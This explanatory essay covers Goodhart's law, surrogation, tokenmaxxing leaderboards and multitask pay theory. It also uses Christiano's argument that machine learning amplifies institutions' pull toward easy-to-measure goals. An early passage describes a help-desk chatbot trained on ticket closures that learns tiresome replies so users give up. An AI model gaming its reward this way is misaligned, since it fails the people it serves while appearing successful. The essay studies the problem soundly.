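# Why institutions favour easy-to-measure goals, and how machine optimisation strengthens the pull

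## What makes a goal easy to measure, and what is the worry?

Organisations steer much of their work by numbers. A police force watches the count of reported crimes, and a school watches its exam results. People mostly want safe streets and educated children, but these are slow and awkward to assess, so organisations use something they can count instead. Economists and anthropologists have written since the 1970s about what goes wrong with this arrangement. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether machine learning makes it worse, because engineers build machine-learning systems to raise whatever number they specify.

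For example, when an employee with a broken laptop writes to a company's help desk, the software opens a ticket, and a technician closes it when the matter is finished. The company wants problems solved, but every evening its managers see the number of tickets closed.

That number is a *measure*, which is a number recorded about some activity, whether or not anything depends on it. It becomes a *target* when the company attaches something to it, such as a bonus, a promotion or next year's budget. An AI developer might attach the decision to release a model, or the reward in training. The company's number is also a *proxy*, because the company uses it in place of a goal that is harder to measure. A number can be all three at once, as the number of tickets closed usually is.

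A goal is easy to measure when someone can score it soon, with little effort and in a way that outsiders accept. Closing tickets at a support desk is such a goal, which is why managers like it. The count is ready the same evening, while a botched repair may not come to light for three weeks. The software already logs every closure, whereas finding out whether a problem really went away means phoning people. Closed tickets can also be added up, unlike half-solved problems. Each closure carries one technician's name, while a lasting fix may owe a good deal to a colleague who rewrote the instructions last year. A finance director who has never visited the desk can read the figure and compare it with last month's, which she can't do with the head technician's opinion that the team is doing well.

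A number can have all of these properties and still not track the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists similar properties that people want in a measure (low cost, availability, immediacy, simplicity, fairness, trust, resistance to corruption) and warns that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important". One of his examples is the h-index, a score for a scientist's research record: a scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. The physicist J.E. Hirsch, who proposed it, recommended it as easy to compute, since anyone could find it by sorting a database of papers by citations. Manheim concludes that the measure was chosen largely because the data were available. He also points out that the desirable properties conflict with one another. The ticket count is cheap to collect, immediate and simple, but it is easy to corrupt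 because the technician being assessed is the person who presses the button.

### Easy and hard goals in pairs

In *What failure looks like*, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) used a voter called Bob to illustrate the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or can build a good predictive model of Bob and use it to search for whatever will persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot use these methods, because no quick result shows which attempt succeeded. She has to understand what she is doing and why it will turn out well. Data still help her improve, but only if she understands what to learn from them.

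Another of his pairs contrasts reducing reported crime with reducing actual crime. A police force can lower the number of reports by preventing burglaries, or by making burglaries so tedious to report that victims stop bothering. Christiano's remaining pairs likewise contrast feeling less uncertain with knowing more about the world, reporting a satisfying life with having a good one, and being rich on paper with having effective control over resources. In ordinary circumstances the two members of each pair tend to move together, which is why people accept the easily measured one as a stand-in for the other.

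### How training works, and the worry in three claims

A machine-learning system is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. In training on a *reward signal*, the program produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This repeats, often millions of times. Suppose the company trains a chatbot for its help desk and scores every conversation 1 if the ticket closes and 0 if it stays open. A reply that gets the laptop working scores 1, and so does a reply so tiresome that the employee gives up and closes the ticket herself. The algorithm receives only the ones and zeros, so training strengthens both habits, according to how reliably each one closes tickets. Nobody has to think of the tiresome reply beforehand, because the chatbot's outputs vary and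 sooner or later include one, which training then makes more likely. In Christiano's description, training produces many candidate policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation), and developers refine and eventually deploy those that "perform well according to some training objective".

Christiano states the worry in two sentences. People already find easy-to-measure goals much easier to pursue, he writes, and he expects machine learning to "widen the gap" because it lets them try out "a huge number of possible strategies". That force will then "combine with and amplify" the institutional and social dynamics "that already favor easily-measured goals". The passage holds three separate claims:

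1. Institutions already favour easy-to-measure goals, with or without computers.
2. Machine learning widens the gap between what people can achieve on easy goals and what they can achieve on hard ones.
3. The institutional habit and the technology reinforce each other, so that together they do more than either would alone.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. The claim about institutions is the most familiar, and it is a common complaint in guidance for managers. *The trouble with performance measures*, from New Zealand's government agency for sport, Sport NZ, includes the charge that organisations pick indicators "for ease of data collection" and not because the indicators validly measure quality. But this is an assertion, and a list of complaints is not enough to show that it is generally true or to explain why.

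Christiano's argument requires machine learning to help more with easy-to-measure goals than with hard-to-measure ones, which would widen the gap between them. It can still help with hard goals, since a chatbot that is good at diagnosing faults solves real problems. The reason to expect uneven help is that trial and error needs a score for every trial. A training run can include millions of attempts if each score comes back within a second, but very few if each takes a year. A critic could reply that systems trained on quick scores pick up a general competence that carries over to slow and vague goals. How far that happens is an empirical question.

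For the two forces to reinforce each other, there must be a separate mechanism linking them. At the help desk, the chatbot might raise the number of tickets closed, leading managers to rely on that number more and move money away from work it doesn't measure, such as rewriting the instructions so that fewer laptops break. But managers might instead distrust a figure that a machine had suddenly doubled and start calling employees to check, in which case the two forces would partly cancel.

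Christiano argues for these claims from general considerations, without data, and says that none of the concerns in the post is new. He then uses the claims to build a much longer-run scenario in which people gradually lose their influence over where society goes.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog and evidently written by Goodhart himself, describes how the idea arose. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate target they could manage. They chose monetary aggregates, which are differently defined totals of the money in an economy. Each country picked the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship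 with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust would have weakened some of them anyway, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant the line as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Decades later, in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of serious articles.

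Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real statistical relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. At the help desk, closures may have tracked solved problems very well for years while nobody's bonus depended on closures. If that arrangement changes, the old data no longer describe how the desk works.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studies of public programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples, from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, shows both kinds of damage. Skolnick looked at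 police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a large number of old, unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. Such false confessions inflated the share of crimes solved and gave burglars sentences that were too light.

Most people know the law in a third wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Strathern (1997) wrote this in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the audit of British universities. It closely follows a sentence from Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, a chapter on the history of accountability: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

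The three versions differ in ways that matter for evidence, although Goodhart's account treats Strathern's sentence as a restatement of the same idea. Goodhart's version is about a relationship between two quantities. It is hedged ("tend to") and can hold without anybody cheating. Campbell's is about people with something to gain. It predicts more corruption where more depends on the number, and it is the only version that includes the harm to the work. Strathern's, which probably owes its success to its brevity, is categorical and leaves out both the statistics and the motive. Read literally, it is too strong, since a company could pay a small bonus on tickets closed and still learn something from the count.

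### Four ways for a proxy to fail

These sayings conflate several mechanisms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) try to separate them into four variants. In their model, a "regulator" has a goal, G, but lacks the information to act on it directly, so it acts on a proxy, M. At the help desk, the regulator is the head of the desk, G is problems solved and M is tickets closed. The variants often occur together, but each can arise alone.

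In the *regressional* variant, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. The head of the desk promotes the technicians with the most closures. Some are very good, and others were lucky enough to get many easy tickets, such as forgotten passwords. If luck and skill vary equally across the staff, a technician who closed forty more tickets than average closed only about twenty of those extra tickets because of skill, on average. Promoting the top closers is still better than promoting at random, but the new team leaders will be less impressive than their figures. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It may account for part of what Goodhart saw, since a central bank that picks the aggregate with the steadiest record is likely to pick one whose record was partly due to chance.

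The *extremal* variant appears when selection reaches values of M far outside the range in which anyone checked the relationship. Suppose most of the company's fifty desks close between twenty and thirty-five tickets per technician per day, and within that range the busier desks solve more problems. One desk closes a hundred and twenty. Head office holds it up as a model for the rest, then discovers that nobody there was gaming the count, but the desk's software opens and closes a ticket every time somebody resets a password. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. The observer may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of data, or the relationship may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge under-reads in winds stronger than it was designed for.

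*Causal* failures come from the regulator's own intervention. Normally, an employee solves a problem and then clicks "resolved", which closes the ticket. The head of the desk notices that closures and solutions go together and sets the software to click "resolved" automatically after 48 hours of silence. Closures jump, and they no longer depend on whether anyone fixed anything. In a subtler version, the measure and the goal share a cause. Experienced technicians both close more tickets and solve more problems, so the head hires only veterans. The desk may well improve, but the remaining differences between technicians' counts mostly reflect which tickets they happened to get, so the count has become a poor guide for the next decision. Causal failures can happen even to a regulator who understands the system. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who uses an accurate map of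 wind speeds to site windmills, and puts up so many in one place that they slow the wind.

The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own goals. If the company pays a bonus per closure, a technician can close tickets on unsolved problems and ask the employee to open new ones, so that one problem counts twice. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Even without a bonus, an outside contractor who knows that the company renews contracts based on closure rates can pass difficult cases to another desk. Borrowers can similarly manipulate a credit score once they learn what raises it. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (2023), an economics paper, analyses this kind of manipulation and finds that statisticians who ignore its costs choose scoring models that are worse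 for society.

If every technician were honest, the bonus tricks would stop, but the lucky promotions, the misleading model desk and the automatic clicks would remain. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the harm any of these does depends on how much power is used to optimise the proxy, which is why they think the subject is especially important for AI. A training run that compares millions of replies by the number of tickets they close optimises that number far harder than a head of desk who picks the best of six reply templates by the same measure.

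## Why do organisations steer by numbers rather than by judgement?

Christiano assumes that institutions favour easy-to-measure goals, with or without computers. Historians, sociologists and accounting researchers have tried to explain why, and most of their explanations apply even to diligent, sensible managers. A manager who could see all the work and had everyone's trust would have little need for numbers, but few managers are in that position.

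### Distance from the work

A finance director comparing fifty help desks can't listen to calls the way the head of one desk can, so she needs reports that are *legible*, meaning that people far from the work can read and compare them. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) argues that making society legible was a large part of how modern governments came to rule. One of his examples is a French tax on doors and windows from the end of the eighteenth century. The state wanted the owners of larger houses to pay more. Officials had to go inside a house to measure it, but they could count its openings from the street, and larger houses usually had more of them. Peasants responded to the tax by building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could make up its losses by charging more per opening, but Scott writes that the harm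 to rural people's health lasted for more than a century.

In another of his cases, officials changed forests to make them easier to count. German foresters of the late eighteenth century wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield each year. They worked out tables for a standard tree, then planted forests to fit the tables, using straight rows of trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce. The first planting grew very well, partly because of soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Later plantings did much worse, and Scott cites production losses of 20 to 30 per cent. The decline of the soil took about a century to become obvious, even though foresters had timber figures every year.

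Companies face the same difficulty as they grow. Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* describes how the founders of a small firm can rely on trust and a shared idea of what they are building. A larger firm has to delegate, most of its new employees care more about their careers than about the founders' vision, and managers start to replace trust with metrics.

### Distrust of the people in charge

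Officials who know the work sometimes still limit their own discretion with a formula, which distance doesn't explain. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide" and argues that officials adopt such formulas when they are under pressure from outsiders who doubt them.

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law let the federal government pay for flood control only if the expected benefits exceeded the costs. For a while the Corps could be fairly relaxed about how it estimated these, but railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies stood to lose from its projects and attacked its estimates. The Corps responded with increasingly strict and uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis, because an engineer who has followed a rule is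 harder to accuse of favouring somebody. Porter contrasts the Corps with the state engineers of nineteenth-century France, who also calculated costs and benefits, often with more mathematical skill, but belonged to a secure elite and felt less need to settle matters by calculation. British actuaries similarly told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace an experienced man's judgement of whether an insurance company was sound.

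If Porter is right, officials adopt numbers where their authority is weak, whether or not the numbers are good measures. The long-serving head of a help desk might persuade the finance director just by saying that things are going well, but a new head whose budget is under threat will bring the ticket count, whether or not it has become a better guide to how many problems the desk solves.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, traces this demand for proof through British public life. During the 1980s and early 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and charities. Auditors can't repeat a surgeon's operations or sit through a lecturer's course, so they mostly inspect an organisation's own systems for checking its work, and the organisation has to produce records for them. Power describes two ways this can go wrong. In some organisations,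 a few administrators deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit is largely a ritual. In others, professionals come to judge their work by the auditors' categories and start to do the work that leaves a good record.

### Why a figure wins the argument

Suppose a head technician writes that Priya closed few tickets in March because she took on a broken payroll connection that nobody else could repair. This explanation is very useful to someone who knows the desk, but nearly useless to a director who is comparing four hundred technicians and has no idea how hard the repair was. The director can easily compare Priya's total of 212 tickets with everybody else's in a spreadsheet.

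The trade-off is central to *Value Capture* (2024), a paper by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen that builds on Porter. Qualitative accounts are rich, but readers need to share a good deal of background with the writer to understand them. People make a number portable by removing that background, so that it means roughly the same thing to strangers. In Priya's case, they removed the reason her month was a good one. Nguyen discusses the subject at length in his book *The Score* (2026). An article in the Indian newspaper DT Next takes from the book the point that standard measures let managers compare many different things but lose what is distinctive about each, so that workers can come to look interchangeable.

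People also tend to give a consideration more weight when it is expressed as a number. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested this with 21 preregistered experiments. Participants chose between options that involved a trade-off, such as one employee who was more likely to advance in the company and another who was more likely to stay. The researchers randomly presented one of the two qualities as a number and the other in words or as a picture. Participants leaned towards the option that was better on the numerical quality. The same thing happened when money was at stake, in hiring tasks and in donations to charity. The researchers attributed this mainly to numbers such as 60 and 75 being easier to compare than phrases such as "likely" and "very likely". In a budget meeting, someone who says that closures will fall by 8 per cent therefore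 has an advantage over someone who says that the instructions are getting out of date, even if the instructions matter more.

This advantage is probably greatest where nobody has said clearly what they want. In the Ribbonfarm essay, the writer admits that he used Twitter without any particular aim and was drawn towards gaining followers and retweets. He began to favour posts with a screenshot of an interesting passage because they got higher "engagement". Then he saw from the detailed figures that people were clicking on the picture to read it and not opening the article he wanted them to read. No one was paying or assessing him, so incentives can't explain his behaviour. His goal was vague, and he used a precise number in its place.

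### Investors, careers and imitation

Managers of listed companies are also judged by investors, who compare each quarter's earnings per share with last year's and with stock-market analysts' forecasts. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives. Of these, 78 per cent said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth, though most of these would accept only a small sacrifice. To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and about 55 per cent would delay starting a new project, even if the company lost a little value as a result.

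These were answers to a questionnaire, and executives may behave differently when real money is at stake. But the answers are unflattering, so the executives seem more likely to have understated than exaggerated. They also had a sensible reason to meet the target. Investors know that a company can usually find a few extra cents of earnings, so they treat even a narrow miss as a sign of deeper trouble, and the share price falls. An executive who ignored the target out of concern for the long run might harm the shareholders she was trying to serve.

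Many executives told Graham and colleagues that they also cared about their own reputations in the job market. A manager who expects to move on in two or three years has little reason to worry about results that arrive in ten. The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies for *Moral Mazes* (1988) and heard about "milking" a plant. A plant manager could put off maintenance and new equipment, report an excellent return, and win promotion before anything broke. His successor got the blame for the breakdown. Senior managers could have prevented this by tracking who had made which decisions, but in the companies Jackall studied they generally didn't.

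Organisations also copy one another. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become similar partly because of laws and powerful customers, partly because they employ professionals with the same training, and partly through imitation. They expected imitation to be strongest where goals are ambiguous and nobody understands the technology well. In one of their examples, a large public television station reorganised itself into divisions like those of a business corporation. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and it duplicated some services, but they adopted it to impress the companies the station dealt with. A measure can spread in the same way without working anywhere, because each organisation that adopts it gives others a reason to do the same.

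### Mistaking the number for the goal

The managers described so far know that the number is only a stand-in for the goal. Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for when people lose sight of this and treat the measure as the goal itself. Surrogation differs from gaming because the person believes the measure. A technician who closes an unsolved ticket for the bonus knows that the laptop is still broken, whereas a head of the help desk who surrogates sees the rising count of closed tickets and believes that more laptops work. Penalties for cheating would not correct that belief.

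In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler examined how pay affects surrogation. Participants in their experiment played managers at an invented company whose measures captured its strategic goal imperfectly. Some were paid based on a single measure of the goal and others on several. Those paid on a single measure were more inclined to act as if it were the strategy itself. A likely reason is that several measures will sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the goal. In a follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and colleagues varied whether participants helped choose the company's strategy. Participants who had helped choose it surrogated less than those who were simply given it.

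Both results come from short exercises with an imaginary firm, so they are weak evidence of how strong surrogation is among people who have worked to the same target for years. Long habit could strengthen it, while contact with angry customers, which the participants did not have, could weaken it. Changing the terms of the task raised and lowered surrogation in the experiments, so dim or dishonest staff are unlikely to be its only cause.

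Nguyen's *value capture* is a broader idea. A person or an institution starts with values that are rich and still developing, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and lets the simplified version take over. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. Prospective law students once had to decide whether they wanted a school with strong teaching, a particular speciality or a commitment to public service, and many now take their idea of the best school from a magazine's ranking. A clear score is pleasant and saves people the trouble of deciding what they care about, so Nguyen doesn't think they are simply confused when they adopt it. But they lose the chance to adjust their values to their own circumstances, because somebody else has fixed the score for everyone.

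### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026 several of the largest technology companies had spent heavily on AI tools but couldn't measure what the tools were worth. Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026) explains why. A new feature may come out a few days early because of the AI or because it was simpler than expected, and an engineer who submits more code doesn't necessarily produce fewer faults. But companies could easily count *tokens*, the pieces of text, each about four characters long, that a language model reads and writes. Every use of the tools adds to the total, which a manager can simply export. Employees began to push the total up for its own sake, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing".

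A Meta employee built a leaderboard named "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens. The highest-ranked user accounted for 281 billion, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at a list price of $5 per million. Some employees left AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the technology publication The Information reported on it in April. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked, and the company kept a separate, official dashboard for its software engineers.

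Claudeonomics users had reasons to care about it, although no executive had ordered it. Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and a new review system offered the best performers bonuses of 200 per cent or more. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. "Keep doing it. No limit," he said. Munis notes that neither Bosworth nor Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was among the top 250.

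Amazon went further and set an official target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. Early in the year it also began to track token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, a summary of reporting by the Financial Times. Some employees set an in-house agent tool called MeshClaw to work on unnecessary tasks. Officially the totals had no effect on performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it" and that tracking "creates perverse incentives". "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for," Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. He still saw a reason for an incentive, because he thought most people wouldn't change how they work without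 one.

Amazon's best-known leaderboard, KiroRank, ended on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). Employees had created it informally, as at Meta. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", and that a spokesperson said the company had never meant the dashboard to promote use for its own sake.

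Fear of looking like a laggard seems to have mattered at least as much as ambition. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, interviewed people at several of these companies. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft didn't want to top the leaderboard, but worried about being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". So he asked the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it. He also had the AI build prototypes of features he never intended to work on, then threw them away. Salesforce showed employees a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another, and let them look up one another's totals. Some looked for the average and then used enough tokens to finish slightly above it. If many people do that, the average rises and everyone has to spend more to keep the same rank.

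These interviews are few and anonymous, so they show how people inflated their use but not how many did. One long-serving engineer at Meta told Gergely he suspected that heavy use was the real goal, because records of it could help train Meta's next coding model. If so, the token count would directly measure what the company wanted, but he had no evidence for this.

The practice has visibly spread by imitation. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) lists token rankings at the investment firm Sequoia, at many of the companies it advises, at the AI company Writer and at Disney, where a dashboard covered about 4,800 technology staff. Writer's chief executive, May Habib, conceded that employees could manipulate the number and that some of the use was worthless, but she defended the ranking and called the matter existential for her company. Some of the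 people encouraging token use had an interest in it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips process most of the world's tokens according to DT Next, said that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

Token counts became a more serious matter when the companies began to cut jobs. In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company, claiming that it had used AI to choose people for layoffs and had disproportionately picked those on medical, parental or family leave (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, 2026). According to Huxiu, the employees allege that Meta measured token use, among other things, and that their scores fell while they were away. Meta denies wrongdoing and says that people made the decisions. No court has ruled on the allegations. Even so, an engineer who had read about the case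 would have had a good reason to keep his token count up, whatever his manager told him about performance reviews.

### From use to results

In a memo that it circulated to engineers in September and published on 27 October, Amazon explained that it had sometimes relied on token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes because the long-term results it cares about arrive late and are hard to trace to one cause. Amazon called these metrics "deeply flawed" and added that everyone there knew it, according to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Yet it didn't drop them. It told engineers that using the metrics "with care and judgement" was "appropriate" when they thought about their careers and their organisation's performance, as The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026) also reported.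 This seems at odds with Amazon's statement to Fortune in June that it discouraged the use of token counts to measure developers' productivity.

Amazon justified the metrics by saying they had so far correlated well with the outputs that matter. That correlation may be real without showing that using more tokens improves results. Good teams often try new tools early, so their skill could explain both the high token count and the good results. In that case, a weaker team would gain nothing by using more tokens. By Goodhart's law, the correlation may also weaken once many people chase the number.

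The memo's practical advice is more sensible. Amazon told managers to find out why the teams in the lowest tenth for AI use were there, and to check whether the heaviest users were delivering correspondingly more. It also told engineers that if the tools didn't help with their work, this was useful information rather than a failure on their part. Shopify, which according to Gergely had the first such leaderboard in 2025, used it in much the same way. Its head of engineering asked the biggest spenders what they were doing, which would have embarrassed anyone using tokens just for show. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cut off access when someone's spending jumped within a day, which caught runaway agents and some faults in its own systems. Gergely thinks it worked well, although much of his evidence comes from the man in charge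 of it.

It also matters which number a company picks. Tom's Hardware distinguishes adoption, meaning how widely people use AI, from how much they use it, which is much easier to inflate. Amazon's 80 per cent target was for adoption, and a developer can meet a weekly target with a single query. Amazon has since turned to "normalised deployments", which Tilo describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to the goal than a token count, but someone still has to decide what counts as useful.

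A measure of activity can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. People still have to review and test code before releasing it, so a team that writes far more code may not release much more software. Gergely compares token counts with lines of code, which companies once treated as an important measure of programmers' productivity. Programmers could easily pad that number, and those who wrote the most code were not necessarily the ones who solved hard problems for the business. A developer at Meta told him that some outages there seemed to come from careless AI-generated code, as if its author had cared more about quantity than quality.

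Mint reports that Uber used up its annual budget for one AI coding tool by April, and that its chief operating officer said productivity and other gains did not match the increased spending.

### The case for numbers

Judgement is often biased, and the people it affects can find it very hard to challenge, so it doesn't follow that these organisations should have trusted it instead.

In *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education*, David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016) studied a large American school district. The district had relied on teachers and parents to suggest which children should take the test for its gifted programme. It then began to give every child a short screening test and kept the same standard for entry. The share of disadvantaged children in the programme rose by 180 per cent. These children could already meet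 the standard, but teachers and parents had not suggested them for the test.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15 per cent longer after the test came in. Managers could overrule the test, and those who did so more often hired people who left sooner. Length of stay is easy to measure and may miss qualities the managers were looking for, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign in the available productivity data that the people hired as exceptions were better workers.

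Numbers can also help outsiders hold powerful people to account. In the early 1990s, Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, worried that too many babies were dying after heart surgery there and gathered figures on the deaths. Senior colleagues were slow to act on them. A public inquiry's report, *Learning from Bristol* (2001), concluded that between 1991 and 1995 some 30 to 35 more children under one had died than would have died at a typical unit. The surgeons' judgement of their own work had not revealed this, and parents had no way to find out for themselves. No bonus or budget depended on Bolsin's figures, so nobody yet had a reason to improve the numbers without improving the surgery.

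## What does economic theory predict when only part of the work can be counted?

Organisations often attach rewards to a number even when the job includes duties that no number covers. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), a classic management essay first published in 1975, collects cases in which this went wrong. At universities, for example, everyone hopes that professors will teach well, but rewards go almost entirely to research. Publications also impress other universities, whereas good teaching is hard to document, so a professor who neglects her students is behaving rationally.

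Another case is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but policyholders mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid and complained only when they were underpaid. The company also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days, which discouraged clerks from writing to ask what operation a surgeon had performed. New clerks soon learned an unofficial rule to pay claims when in doubt.

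Kerr suggests four causes for such arrangements. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards. He thinks these can work in the highly predictable parts of an organisation but tend to displace its goals elsewhere. Managers also reward the parts of a job they can easily see. The other two causes have little to do with measurement. Some people privately want the behaviour they complain about, and some put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. Several of his examples don't depend on measurement either. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the same person competent. Of 598 cases begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity, though most of these people may have been incapacitated.

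Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations, including some that Kerr had criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. Rewarding one goal while hoping for the other can then be sensible. A help desk that pays for speed while its head keeps asking for care might get a tolerable amount of both. The result depends on how large the reward for speed is and how much care the technicians give up to earn it.

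### A worker with two tasks

In the standard economic model of pay, an employer (the *principal*) hires a worker (the *agent*) for a single task. Pay by results makes the worker try harder, but it also makes her income depend partly on luck, and most people want extra money for bearing that risk, so the employer has to balance the two. The model implies that pay by results should be common, and it could not easily explain why so many people earn a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, found an explanation by giving the worker more than one task.

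Suppose a technician puts effort t₁ into clearing tickets and t₂ into preventing faults, for instance by rewriting the instructions. The company gains B(t₁, t₂), and the technician bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) in time and fatigue. The company can't observe either effort directly. It sees a ticket count x₁ = t₁ + ε₁, where ε₁ is luck, with an average of zero and a variance of σ₁², but it has no measure of t₂. It pays a linear wage, α₁x₁ + β, where β is a fixed salary and α₁ is the bonus per ticket counted.

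The technician's dislike of risk is r. With the kind of luck and the kind of risk aversion that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, she values an uncertain wage at its average minus ½rα₁²σ₁². The whole arrangement is therefore worth this much to her:

α₁t₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα₁²σ₁²

The company keeps B(t₁, t₂) − α₁t₁ − β. Adding this to the technician's payoff cancels out the wage and leaves a joint surplus of B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα₁²σ₁². The salary only divides this surplus between them, so the best bonus maximises the surplus, given how the technician responds.

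Her response depends on how work on one task affects the cost of the other. B₁ and B₂ are what the company gains from a little more effort on each task, and C₁ and C₂ are what that effort costs her. C₁₁ is the rate at which C₁ rises as she does more of task 1, and C₂₂ is the same for task 2. C₁₂ is the rate at which more work on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for her time and attention. The best bonus then follows in three steps.

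1. The technician works on tickets until a little more effort costs her as much as it earns, so C₁ = α₁. Prevention earns her nothing extra, so she does it only until it becomes a burden, where C₂ = 0. This needn't mean doing none, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work willingly.
2. If the company raises the bonus slightly, t₁ goes up by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit of bonus. Prevention has now become more tiring, so for every unit that t₁ rises, t₂ falls by C₁₂/C₂₂.
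3. Each extra unit of effort on tickets therefore brings the company B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ and costs the technician α₁. Meanwhile the cost of risk rises by rα₁σ₁² for each unit of bonus. The surplus is largest where the net gain from effort equals the added cost of risk.

Solving for the bonus gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The top line is the value of effort on tickets minus the value of the prevention it displaces. The bottom line reduces the bonus further to allow for risk.

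The two economists had justified the linear wage in earlier work, which showed that it is the best contract when a worker can keep adjusting her effort and see how she is doing. They think the model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, but fits pay over a whole career less well.

### The help desk in numbers

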